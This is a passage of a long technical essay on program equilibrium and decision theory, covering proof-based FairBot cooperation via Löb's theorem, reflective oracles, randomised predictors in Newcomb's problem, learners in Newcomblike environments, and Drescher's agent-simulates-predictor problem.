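No computer can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch gave FairBot a limit. It checks all proofs of up to k symbols and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do against each other, and all of them either got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports a similar response from about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% of them expected the programs to reach the limit without finding a proof and therefore defect.

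For large enough k, the programs cooperate. Critch proved this with a version of Löb's theorem that counts symbols. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then:

**If S proves that □ of length f(k) of p(k) implies p(k), for every k, then there is a threshold above which S proves p(k) for every k.**

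For two FairBots, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself", and f(k) is k. FairBot cooperates if p(k) has a proof within k symbols, so the condition holds, and the programs cooperate when k is above the threshold.

How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof gets when someone turns it into a proof that a proof exists. Critch argues that in a well-designed system the length increases only by a constant factor. In that case, f has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, and f(k) = k easily does.

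The logarithm comes from the number of digits in k. S has one general proof, of fixed length, that covers every k above the threshold. To apply it to a particular k, one adds a few symbols and the digits of k. If the general proof took a million symbols, the version for k = 1,000,000,000 would take about two million on Critch's estimate, well within the limit of a billion. The proof therefore still fits when the limit is raised.

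The theorem doesn't give the threshold as a number. When k is too small, the programs can't prove anything useful and defect. Critch and colleagues point out that ten symbols are too few to prove even that an unconditional defector defects, although a billion symbols, about 200,000 pages, would be plenty. They left keeping track of the exact proof lengths as an open problem.

The two players don't need the same limit either. Critch also considers programs that allow longer proofs when the opponent's source code is long, since a proof about the opponent may have to quote that code. An allowance slightly above six times the square of the code's length satisfies his conditions if proofs about proofs grow by a constant factor. For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, that is about six million extra symbols. Any two such programs cooperate if both limits are above some threshold.

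The old dispute about Newcomb's problem comes up here. When FairBot chooses, it has already proved that its opponent will cooperate, so a causal decision theorist could say that FairBot should defect and take the higher payoff. Critch replies that no program can get that payoff against FairBot, because if the program were going to defect, FairBot would have found no proof that it cooperates.

### What proofs about "if" can do

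FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof-based agent of Slepnev's kind would instead work out what follows from its own cooperation. Critch and colleagues study one such program, CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove within k symbols that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For large k, two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if the other does, and they also cooperate with FairBot. This is again because a short proof of mutual cooperation would lead both programs to cooperate.

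DIMCID, a mirror image of this program, can defect because of a spurious proof. It defects if it can prove that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues asked, as an easy exercise, what it does against a program that always cooperates, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues report that Löb's theorem refutes this answer. If DIMCID found a proof of the quoted statement, it would defect, which would make "I cooperate" false and the whole statement true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists for large k, so DIMCID defects.

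CIMCIC doesn't have this problem. When it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", it cooperates, so its opponent must cooperate too. When DIMCID proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", it defects. This makes the "if" clause false, so the statement is true whatever the opponent does.

### Simulators and provers with the same default

The advantage of proof is clearest when both methods use the same default. Here are two programs for the prisoner's dilemma, one of which simulates its opponent for N steps while the other searches for proofs of up to k symbols. C means cooperate and D means defect:

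```
def simulator(opponent):
    answer = run(opponent, simulator, N)
    return C if answer == C else D

def prover(opponent):
    found = proof_search(k, opponent, "opponent(prover) == C")
    return C if found else D
```

Two simulators run out of time and defect against each other, because each simulated program is still running its own simulation when its N steps are up. The same thing happens to the contrary agent inside the limited predictor's simulation.

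Giving one simulator more steps doesn't help. Suppose one has 100 steps and the other a million. The first runs out of time and defects. The second has enough steps to simulate the first until it defects, so it defects too. Two provers with the same default, however, cooperate if k is large enough.

Changing the default reverses both results. A simulator that cooperates unless its simulation shows the opponent defecting cooperates with its copy. At least one of the two runs out of time and cooperates by default, and the other either simulates that cooperation or also runs out of time. A prover that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects is called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Critch and colleagues show that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large.

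| | Default is to defect | Default is to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Two simulators | both defect | both cooperate |
| Two provers, large k | both cooperate | both defect |

So simulators end up following their default, unlike provers, which depart from it. A simulator can predict cooperation only if the chain of simulations ends in a program that cooperates without waiting for another. When the default is defection, no program does this, although one that stops simulating at random can. Provers don't need such a program. If they can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead both of them to cooperate, then by Löb's theorem they can prove mutual cooperation itself, and so they cooperate.

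The table also shows that a program's default can be a misleading guide to its behavior. What a prover does when it finds a proof matters more here than what it does otherwise. For example, CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator.

The provers never run each other, but their search for a proof is slow because they check every string, a method Critch and colleagues call terribly inefficient. Their theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would finish in a tiny fraction of a second, but someone would have to know that proof in advance, and it might not work against an opponent with different code. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two such programs could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer with a better search, but left this as an open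 problem.

### Checking the proofs by machine

It is easy to make mistakes about programs that reason about each other, as the DIMCID exercise shows. Duclaux and colleagues have therefore written the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the approximately 159,000 lines, but this doesn't make the proofs less reliable, because the checker accepts only valid ones. Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs would do instead of running them, because the programs' proof searches are finite but far too long to carry out.

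Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the bounded FairBot plays CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, for every k. The two programs are mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged everywhere. Critch and colleagues had guessed the result and saw that this symmetry would almost prove it, but the proof checker might treat the two words differently. Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system that treats them alike, so exchanging the words turns any proof into another of the same length. A program and its mirror image therefore always do opposite things against each other. Nobody can exploit FairBot, so it must be the one that defects.

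They also worked out how eight programs play against one another, and they simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread. Every one of these populations ended in full cooperation. The bounded FairBot is the only program that appears in every equilibrium where everyone cooperates, and in each of them both players use it at least one time in nine. The results depend on which programs take part, though in three larger collections at least 97.5% of the populations also reached full cooperation.

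These programs can identify their opponent exactly. In another set of simulations, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a probability for each possible opponent, and had it cooperate if the probability of facing one it would cooperate with was high enough. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it gets the opponent's exact identity. When the required probability was 80% and the programs judged similarity by behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. When the required probability was 100%, only full transparency was enough.

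### Why defaults are hard to prove

A few of the games between these programs remain unsettled. The hard cases are those where one program has to prove that another will follow its default, because this means proving that the other's search fails.

A search for proofs of up to k symbols covers finitely many strings, so if it fails, there is a proof that it fails, but that proof may be longer than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with another diagonal argument. Their program AntiBot searches up to k symbols for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. A sound system can't contain such a proof, because AntiBot would find it and cooperate. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, but proving this takes more than k symbols.

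This limits what a predictor can do by proof. It may be able to predict an agent that acts because it found a proof, as the FairBots predict each other. If the agent acts because it found no proof, the predictor may run out of symbols before it can prove that, and it then gives its default answer.

A simple opponent is enough to cause the problem. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof of up to k symbols that its opponent is CUPOD, and defects only if it finds one. The search fails against FairBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Both programs cooperate if such a proof exists; otherwise, FairBot defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

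Duclaux and colleagues connect this case to an open problem in logic. For any number n, a sound system can prove that it has no contradiction of length n or less, but nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols is enough. They show that if FairBot finds its proof for large k, the answer is yes. In their main results they assume it doesn't find one, then repeat the calculations assuming it does. Two of the pairings among their eight programs change, and the share of simulated populations that reach full cooperation falls from 100% to 95.9%.

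## Letting the prediction be a probability

A contrary agent that learns a definite forecast makes it false, whether the forecast came from a simulation, a proof or a default. Suppose the predictor instead states a probability p that the agent will take one box, and is right if the agent does so with probability p. On this view, the contradiction comes from demanding certainty, and it disappears once the forecast can be a probability and the agent can choose at random.

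Suppose the predictor draws its forecast at random, "one-boxing" with probability p and "two-boxing" otherwise. The contrary agent does the opposite of the forecast it receives, so it takes one box with probability 1 − p. The predictor's probability for one-boxing is correct only if p = 1 − p, so p must be 1/2, although every individual forecast is still false.

There is also a forecast that matches the agent's probability of one-boxing whenever that probability changes continuously with the forecast p. If we plot the probability against p, with both running from 0 to 1, the graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. The graph has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the agent's probability equals the forecast.

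This argument doesn't apply to Askell's Bob, who defies probabilities as well as definite forecasts, because his graph jumps from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 1/2 without touching the diagonal. So giving a probability is not enough, and the predictor also has to prevent Bob from distinguishing a forecast of exactly 1/2 from one slightly below it.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an imaginary device that does this. A program can ask it questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where p is any fraction between 0 and 1. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, under three rules:

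- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random.

M may consult the same oracle, even about itself. An oracle is reflective if its answers obey the rules for programs that use those very answers. Here is the contrary agent written for such an oracle, with 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing:

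```
def contrary():
    return 1 - oracle(contrary, 0.5)
```

Let q be the chance that the oracle answers 1 here. The program returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. Suppose 1 − q is greater than 1/2. Then the oracle must always answer 1, so q is 1 and the program never returns 1. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − q is less than 1/2. Then the oracle must always answer 0, so q is 0 and the program always returns 1. This is a contradiction too.
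3. So 1 − q is exactly 1/2. The third rule applies, and the oracle answers 1 half the time.

If the threshold is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same reasoning gives q = 0.7, and the program returns 1 with probability 0.3. Whatever the threshold, a program that does the opposite of what is predicted returns 1 with exactly that probability.

By asking more questions, Bob could estimate his probability to any accuracy, but he could not find its exact value. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show how a program can narrow down a probability by repeated halving, asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. The program never reaches the exact value because a random answer at a tie looks like any other answer. No program that uses this oracle can therefore implement Bob's rule, and the nearest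 available program is the contrary one above.

An agent that always does what the predictor forecasts can be written as a program that returns `oracle(conformist, 0.5)`. The values 0, 1/2 and 1 for q all satisfy the rules. Any one reflective oracle gives one of these answers, but another oracle may give a different one. Reflection therefore guarantees at least one consistent prediction, but it doesn't determine which one the predictor makes when there are several.

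### Why such an oracle exists

A table could list the chance of a 1 for every question to the oracle and for every program, though many of its entries may be wrong. A revision changes the oracle's answers to ones that the rules permit given each program's listed chance, then recomputes each program's chance from its next step and the listed answers. A table that is a permitted revision of itself describes a reflective oracle.

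Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such a table exists. The theorem applies to rules that sometimes permit several revisions, provided that every mixture of two permitted revisions is also permitted. It also requires a condition about limits, which the rules satisfy. The third rule ensures that mixtures are permitted by letting the oracle answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1 when a program's probability is exactly p. If the oracle had to give a definite answer in that case, it could not answer 1 with the one probability that the contrary program needs.

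The proof also covers programs that might never halt. For these, the oracle must answer 1 if the probability of returning 1 is greater than p, and 0 if the probability of returning 0 is greater than 1 − p. It may divide the remaining probability, that the program runs forever, between the two answers in any way. If a program only loops, any answer is correct.

Kakutani's theorem is a standard way to prove that games have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Reflective oracles are closely related to such equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent that chooses between act 0 and act 1 by asking the oracle one question about an auxiliary program. If u₀ and u₁ are the average payoffs of the two acts, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is greater than 1/2 exactly when act 1 pays more.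 For example, when u₀ is 0.5 and u₁ is 0.75, the probability is 0.625. The agent asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and performs the act whose number the oracle returns.

The payoffs may depend on other agents that choose in the same way. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If both could predict each other with certainty, one of them would always want to switch. With a reflective oracle, each shows heads with probability 1/2. Agents that use a reflective oracle in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it.

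These agents follow causal decision theory, so in Newcomb's problem they take both boxes. The predictor consults the oracle, correctly forecasts two-boxing and leaves the second box empty. A consistent forecast exists, but this doesn't settle which choice is rational.

### No program can replace the oracle

As shown earlier, no predictor program can always answer, be right about every agent that decides, and let agents compute its answer. A reflective oracle comes close to doing all three, using probabilities instead of definite forecasts, but only because it isn't a program.

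Suppose a program could compute, to within 1/3, the oracle's chance of answering 1. A contrary agent could then compute this chance for the question about itself, and return 0 if the computed value was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The agent uses no randomness, so it always returns the same number. If that number is 1, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, so the computed value is at least 2/3 and the agent returns 0. If the number is 0, the computed value is at most 1/3 and the agent returns 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the contrary agent still defeats any oracle whose chances it can compute this closely.

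The next best thing is a program whose successive guesses converge on the oracle's answers. The original proof gave no method for finding a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proved that such a program exists. At stage k, its search considers only the first k questions and rounds the probabilities of the oracle's answers to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs for k steps and checks whether the answers have already broken a rule. If they haven't, it extends its table of answers to the next question. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and tries a different table.

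Each table has only finitely many extensions, and because a reflective oracle exists, at least one path never breaks a rule. The search therefore changes each entry only finitely many times. But nobody can tell which change will be the last, so an answer that has stood for a billion stages may still be wrong. A predictor that must fill the box at noon can use only its current guess, and an agent that computes the same guess can contradict it.

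Wyeth and colleagues extended the 2016 result from two possible answers to any finite number, whose probabilities add up to 1. They also applied it to an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. They note that only some reflective oracles are computable in the limit.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. Without a shared oracle, the predictor's oracle could have the conformist one-boxing while the conformist's own oracle has it two-boxing. The forecast would then be false even though both oracles follow their rules. They think the assumption is more sensible when a single agent uses the oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

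### Stopping at random

Random stopping, the method of Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma, needs no oracle. Let e be the small probability with which that program cooperates outright instead of simulating its opponent and copying it. Let D be the average number of programs in the chain of simulations when it plays a copy of itself, counting the first. The first program always runs, and with probability 1 − e it starts a simulation whose own chain has average length D. So:

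D = 1 + (1 − e)D, which gives D = 1/e.

A chain has more than n programs with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1/10, about one chain in 200 has more than 50 programs, and the probability of an endless chain is zero.

The act at the bottom of the chain determines what every program above it does. If the programs defect there instead of cooperating, both players always defect, and the average depth is still 1/e. Whoever writes such a program has to choose the bottom act as carefully as the default of a simulator with a step limit.

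Lowering e makes the program harder to exploit but increases the computation it needs. The program cooperates with probability e even against an opponent that always defects. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5. An unconditional defector then gets 1 + 4e on average. With e at 1/10, that is 1.4, well below the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Reducing e to 1/100 lowers the defector's average to 1.04 but lengthens the average chain from ten programs to a hundred.

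A predictor can use the same device against the contrary agent. Let it forecast one-boxing outright with probability e, and otherwise simulate the agent and forecast whatever the agent does. The agent runs the predictor with fresh random numbers and does the opposite. Write f for the chance of a one-boxing forecast. The agent takes one box with probability 1 − f, so:

f = e + (1 − e)(1 − f), which gives f = 1/(2 − e).

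With e at 1/10, the predictor forecasts one-boxing 52.6% of the time and the agent one-boxes 47.4% of the time. With e at 1/100, the figures are 50.25% and 49.75%. Both approach the oracle's answer of 1/2 as e shrinks, and every chain ends with probability one. The random numbers must be fresh, because if the agent could rerun the predictor with the numbers the predictor used to fill the real box, the agent would learn the real forecast and could falsify it every time.

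### What simulating programs can achieve together

Simulation has a practical advantage over proof, since a program can run an opponent even when it can't prove anything about the opponent's output. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, for which such proofs may be impossible. They compare programs that simulate with a benchmark from Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs that compare source code, as CliqueBot does, can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. These programs are as brittle as CliqueBot, however.

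Cooper and colleagues show that simulating programs can sustain nearly the same range of outcomes if all the programs can read a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place, reconstructs those rounds by simulation, and responds to what happened in them. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, just as a player in a game that might end after any round doesn't know which round is the last.

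One example has three players. The second and third can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. The first player can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If all cooperate, each gets 6. If the second player defects alone, it gets 11, or 8 if the first player punishes it. Since 8 is still more than 6, punishment by one player isn't enough. If the third player also defects in response, the second gets only 5. To sustain cooperation, the first player has to know whom to punish.

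Oesterheld's original program can't determine which player defected first. It can safely simulate only one opponent, and if the second player defects in that simulation, that player may only be responding to an earlier defection by the third. The newer programs can identify who defected first because they have access to the whole imaginary history.

Without shared random numbers, simulating programs cannot sustain every outcome on Tennenholtz's list, and Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes these programs can sustain. Cooper and colleagues prove a comparable result for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's act. The three-player example is such a game, so cooperation is possible there even when the programs draw their random numbers separately.

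### What a matched probability pays

A predictor that matches the agent's probabilities can still be wrong about half of the agent's acts. If the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor independently forecasts one-boxing with the same probability, the forecast is correct with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 1 for an agent that never randomises, but only 1/2 when p is 1/2. With a transparent box, the predictor can be wrong even more often. A rebel who sees a full box half the time falsifies every forecast, even though the predictor has the rebel's probability of one-boxing exactly right.

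For Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor fills the second box with probability p, independently of the agent's own draw. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, calculates the average payoff by adding up the cases:

- One box, and it is full: probability p², payoff $1,000,000.
- One box, and it is empty: probability p(1 − p), payoff $0.
- Both boxes, with the second full: probability p(1 − p), payoff $1,001,000.
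- Both boxes, with the second empty: probability (1 − p)², payoff $1,000.

The sum simplifies to 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). It rises by $9,990 for each percentage point added to p, so the best agent takes one box with certainty. A reader objected that nobody can predict a coin toss with 100% accuracy. Aaronson replied that the predictor doesn't need to, since knowing the probability is enough to make one-boxing the best policy. Randomising lowers the agent's average payoff, but it gives the agent some chance of $1,001,000, which was impossible when both players were programs without randomness.

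Such a predictor is easy to build when the agent is a program that halts. The predictor can run the agent once, using the predictor's own random numbers, and fill the box if the agent one-boxes in that run. This fills the box with probability exactly p, without the predictor having to calculate p.

Nozick's own rule was much harsher. In a note to his 1969 paper, he stipulated that if the being predicts that you will consciously randomise, for example by flipping a coin, it leaves the second box empty. A more lenient predictor might fill the box whenever one-boxing is the more likely choice. The three rules give these average payoffs:

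| Probability of one-boxing | Box filled with probability p | Box filled if p is above 1/2 | Nozick's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,010 | $1,000,010 | $10 |
| 0.51 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 | $490 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $500 | $500 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the lenient rule, an agent with p above 1/2 always does better by moving p slightly closer to 1/2, so no policy is best. Nozick's rule removes the incentive to randomise, but it is more a penalty for randomising than a forecast of what the agent will take. It also requires the predictor to distinguish certainty from near-certainty. An agent that takes both boxes one time in a thousand has about a 90% chance of taking one box in all of a hundred test runs, so a predictor that relied on such tests would usually mistake it for a pure one-boxer.

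Leslie (1991) imagines a predictor that does better than any of these. The chooser has played twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could, and the predictor has been right every time. It forecasts the outcome of a coin toss as well as the chooser's tendency to toss one. If the agent is a program, the predictor knows its random numbers in advance. Randomizing then doesn't protect the agent, and there is again no consistent prediction for a rebel who sees the box.

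### Learners that never settle

So far the agent has chosen p once and for all. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study agents that learn by trial and error in an environment that responds to their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose each act. These agents estimate each act's reward from experience and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate, while still trying the others occasionally.

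In Newcomb's problem with matched probabilities, such a learner can settle only on two-boxing, which pays $1,000. At any given p, one-boxing pays $1,000,000p on average and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The learner therefore takes both boxes more often, which lowers p and with it the payoff of both acts. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats one-boxing as clearly optimal in this form of the problem, which is true if one compares policies, but these learners compare acts.

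Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is a best act given that the learner follows that policy. A learner that stops exploring could keep one-boxing, but only because it would never find out that two-boxing pays more.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to the agent's probabilities. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, as the proof for reflective oracles does. But a learner may be unable to reach such a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that picks whichever city it estimates to be better, apart from occasional experiments, never gives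 the two cities equal probability, so it can't settle on any policy.

Other learners give a slightly better act only a slightly higher probability, and make their choices less random over time. Bell and colleagues simulated these learners in a variant where the only ratifiable policy is to choose Aleppo two times in three. The learners reliably settled on that policy, as long as they reduced the randomness slowly enough.

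Even gradual learners fail in the Repellor Problem, which Bell and colleagues constructed to show this failure. It has three acts, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. But close to that policy, the rewards push the learner away from it. Under fairly general conditions, with probability one, the learner's policy never settles.

The same may happen in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, if a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. In simulations, a learner that picks the act with the highest estimate moved from one act to the next in cycles that kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that even the long-run frequencies of the three acts never settle.

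## When the agent can work out what the predictor said

An agent with enough computing power to run the predictor's code can work out the forecast even if the box is opaque. A contrary agent would then make the forecast false, but an agent that only wants money has no such aim, and its predictor can be right every time. Being able to compute the forecast can still cost this agent almost a million dollars.

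The computer scientist Gary Drescher described the problem in April 2010 on a mailing list about decision theory. Slepnev published it as "agent simulates predictor" in *Example decision theory problem* in 2011. Drescher said in a comment that he had distilled the problem from similar cases of the prisoner's dilemma, which Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, had already discussed with others.

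### How the stronger agent ends up with $1,000

The predictor in Drescher's problem has too few computing steps to run the agent. It relies instead on knowing which decision theory the agent uses and how much computing power it has. The agent can run the predictor from start to finish. It follows updateless decision theory, like Slepnev's self-timing agent. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. The agent runs the predictor and learns the forecast.
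2. The forecast now has probability 1 for the agent, and it keeps that probability whichever act the agent supposes it will take. The agent therefore sees no connection between its act and the contents of the box.
3. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, because it knows that the agent will compute the forecast and that either forecast leads to two-boxing. It leaves the second box empty.
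5. The agent's simulation shows an empty box. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The forecast is correct, and the agent has made no mistakes in its calculations. But Drescher points out that the agent would be better off with a decision theory that doesn't two-box here, if the predictor could deduce that the agent wouldn't two-box.

Updateless decision theory fails here because it covers what the agent observes but not what it calculates. Once the agent has calculated the forecast, it treats the forecast as a fact of arithmetic. The failure is surprising, since the theory is meant to stop an agent from changing its policy after it learns something. An updateless agent can, for example, look into a full transparent box and still take only that box.

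One reader of Slepnev's post objected that the problem contradicts itself, because the forecast correctly predicts the agent's choice yet stays the same whatever the agent chooses. But the agent makes only one choice, and the forecast matches it. When the agent considers the act it doesn't take, it assumes the forecast would have been the same, and the dispute is over whether it should assume this.

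### Slepnev's version with proofs

Slepnev turned the story into two proof searches. The agent generates all proofs up to length M and takes the act with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor generates all proofs up to a much smaller length N. If it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills or empties the box accordingly. The predictor's formal system has an extra axiom that the agent's formal system is consistent.

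With this axiom, the predictor can prove that the agent will two-box:

1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that the second box holds X dollars, where X is either 0 or 1,000,000.
2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. Suppose it one-boxes anyway. Then it must also have proved that one-boxing pays some amount greater than X + 1,000.
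4. If it really one-boxes, the record of its run is a proof that it does. The agent's system would then prove two different values for the same payoff, which is a contradiction.
5. The extra axiom says that the agent's system has no contradictions. So the agent two-boxes.

This argument can fit within N symbols because it never writes out the agent's long search.

A reader complained that Slepnev hadn't said what the predictor does if it finds no proof, and expected that it wouldn't find one. The rules do need a default, since without one the first step couldn't assume that X has a value. But the choice of default makes no difference, because the argument works for either value of X, so the predictor finds its proof and never uses the default.

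Another reader thought the extra axiom gave the predictor an unfair advantage, and noted that the agent can't simply have a matching one. Suppose each system had an axiom that the other is consistent. The agent's system could then prove its own consistency, because if it contained a contradiction, the predictor's system could check the proof of that contradiction and so prove that the agent's system is inconsistent. This would conflict with the predictor's axiom and make the predictor's system inconsistent too, which would contradict the agent's axiom. By Gödel's theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The same argument applies to the predictor's system, so both would be useless.

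### When the agent's system trusts the predictor's

The post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares this case with one that turns out well, using Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is the stronger system and proves that PA is sound, but PA can't prove that ZFC, or even PA itself, is sound.

Both cases rely on a lemma about any program that returns 1 or 2:

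**If ZFC has a short proof that the program finishes within N steps, then ZFC has a short proof that the program returns 1 exactly when PA proves that it returns 1.**

"Short" here means roughly as long as the number N written in digits. The lemma has two halves. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then the program does return 1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. If the program returns 1, the record of its run provides a PA proof of this. That record may be enormous, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists.

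In the first case, the predictor searches PA proofs until it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. The agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N. It looks first for a proof that one of its acts pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000 and finally $0. As soon as it finds such a proof, it takes that act. If it finds none, it two-boxes.

For large enough N, this agent gets the million. By the lemma, ZFC quickly proves that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box in exactly that case, so ZFC also proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent can't find a proof that either act pays $1,001,000, because it would then take that act and receive some other amount, and ZFC would be inconsistent. So it one-boxes. Since its run is finite, PA proves this, and the predictor fills the box.

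The second case swaps the two searches. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and leaves the box empty if it finds nothing. The agent searches all PA proofs, though a real program could do so only up to some very large limit. By the lemma, the predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that it does. If the box is full, PA proves this, so the agent finds that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and takes both. If the box is empty, PA proves that too, and the best payoff the agent can find is $1,000 for taking both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent two-boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

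| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor searches | PA, no length limit | ZFC, up to length N |
| Agent searches | ZFC, up to length N | PA, no length limit |
| System that trusts the other | the agent's | the predictor's |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The exchange changes two things at once, so we can't tell from these cases alone whether the agent loses because of a lack of trust or because of too much computing power. A third combination helps to separate these causes. The agent has both advantages, ZFC and a search long enough to work out the forecast, while the predictor still searches PA proofs up to length N and leaves the box empty by default.

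Suppose this predictor filled the box. It would have proved in PA that the agent one-boxes, and PA is sound, so the agent would one-box. But the agent would also have proved that the box is full and that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so it would two-box. This contradiction means the box must be empty. The agent proves that too, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

So trusting the predictor doesn't help an agent of this design if it can run the predictor before choosing. Trust probably still matters for an agent that can't, because with only PA and a short search, it would have no evident way to prove within its limit that the forecast will match its act, and it would two-box by default.

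### Is two-boxing simply correct?

Perhaps the agent is right to take both boxes and accept the $1,000. A commenter on the post about the two cases noted that in the losing case, and in Slepnev's version, the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. As far as this agent can prove, the predictor is just a program with a known output, and it has no proof that the output would have been different if it had chosen differently.

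Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues more generally that the usual arguments for one box and for two are incomplete until one considers how the predictor makes its prediction. He thinks doing so supports a form of causal decision theory. One participant in the early discussions of Drescher's problem put the point more bluntly, saying that the predictor's answer doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so the predictor might as well be a rock that the problem stipulates has "two-boxing" written on it.

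The comparison with a rock leaves out that the predictor forecasts two-boxing because of how this kind of agent reasons. It would give a different forecast for an agent that reasoned differently. The defence based on missing trust is also too narrow, because the agent with ZFC and the longer search still ends up with $1,000 even though it can prove that its predictor never falsely forecasts one-boxing.

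The commenter who suggested that two-boxing might be right had a different worry. The agent's system proves "if I one-box, I get $0" but not "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". Both statements are true, because the agent doesn't one-box. The agent acts on the one it proves, though one might have expected it to find proofs of both or of neither.

### Choosing a policy after little thought

If thinking too long causes the loss, the agent could decide how to respond to the forecast before it knows what it is. Abram Demski developed a version of this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on whether statements are true.

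Suppose the agent can run the inductor for n stages before it has to act. At a much earlier stage, f(n), it uses the inductor's probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and outputs an act. The agent then runs the inductor up to stage n and performs the act that the policy outputs.

In Demski's form of Drescher's problem, the predictor runs the same kind of inductor as the agent, but for fewer stages. It might fill the box if it assigns at least 95% probability to the agent one-boxing. The difference between strong axioms and long searches disappears here, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to rely on the results of stronger proof systems.

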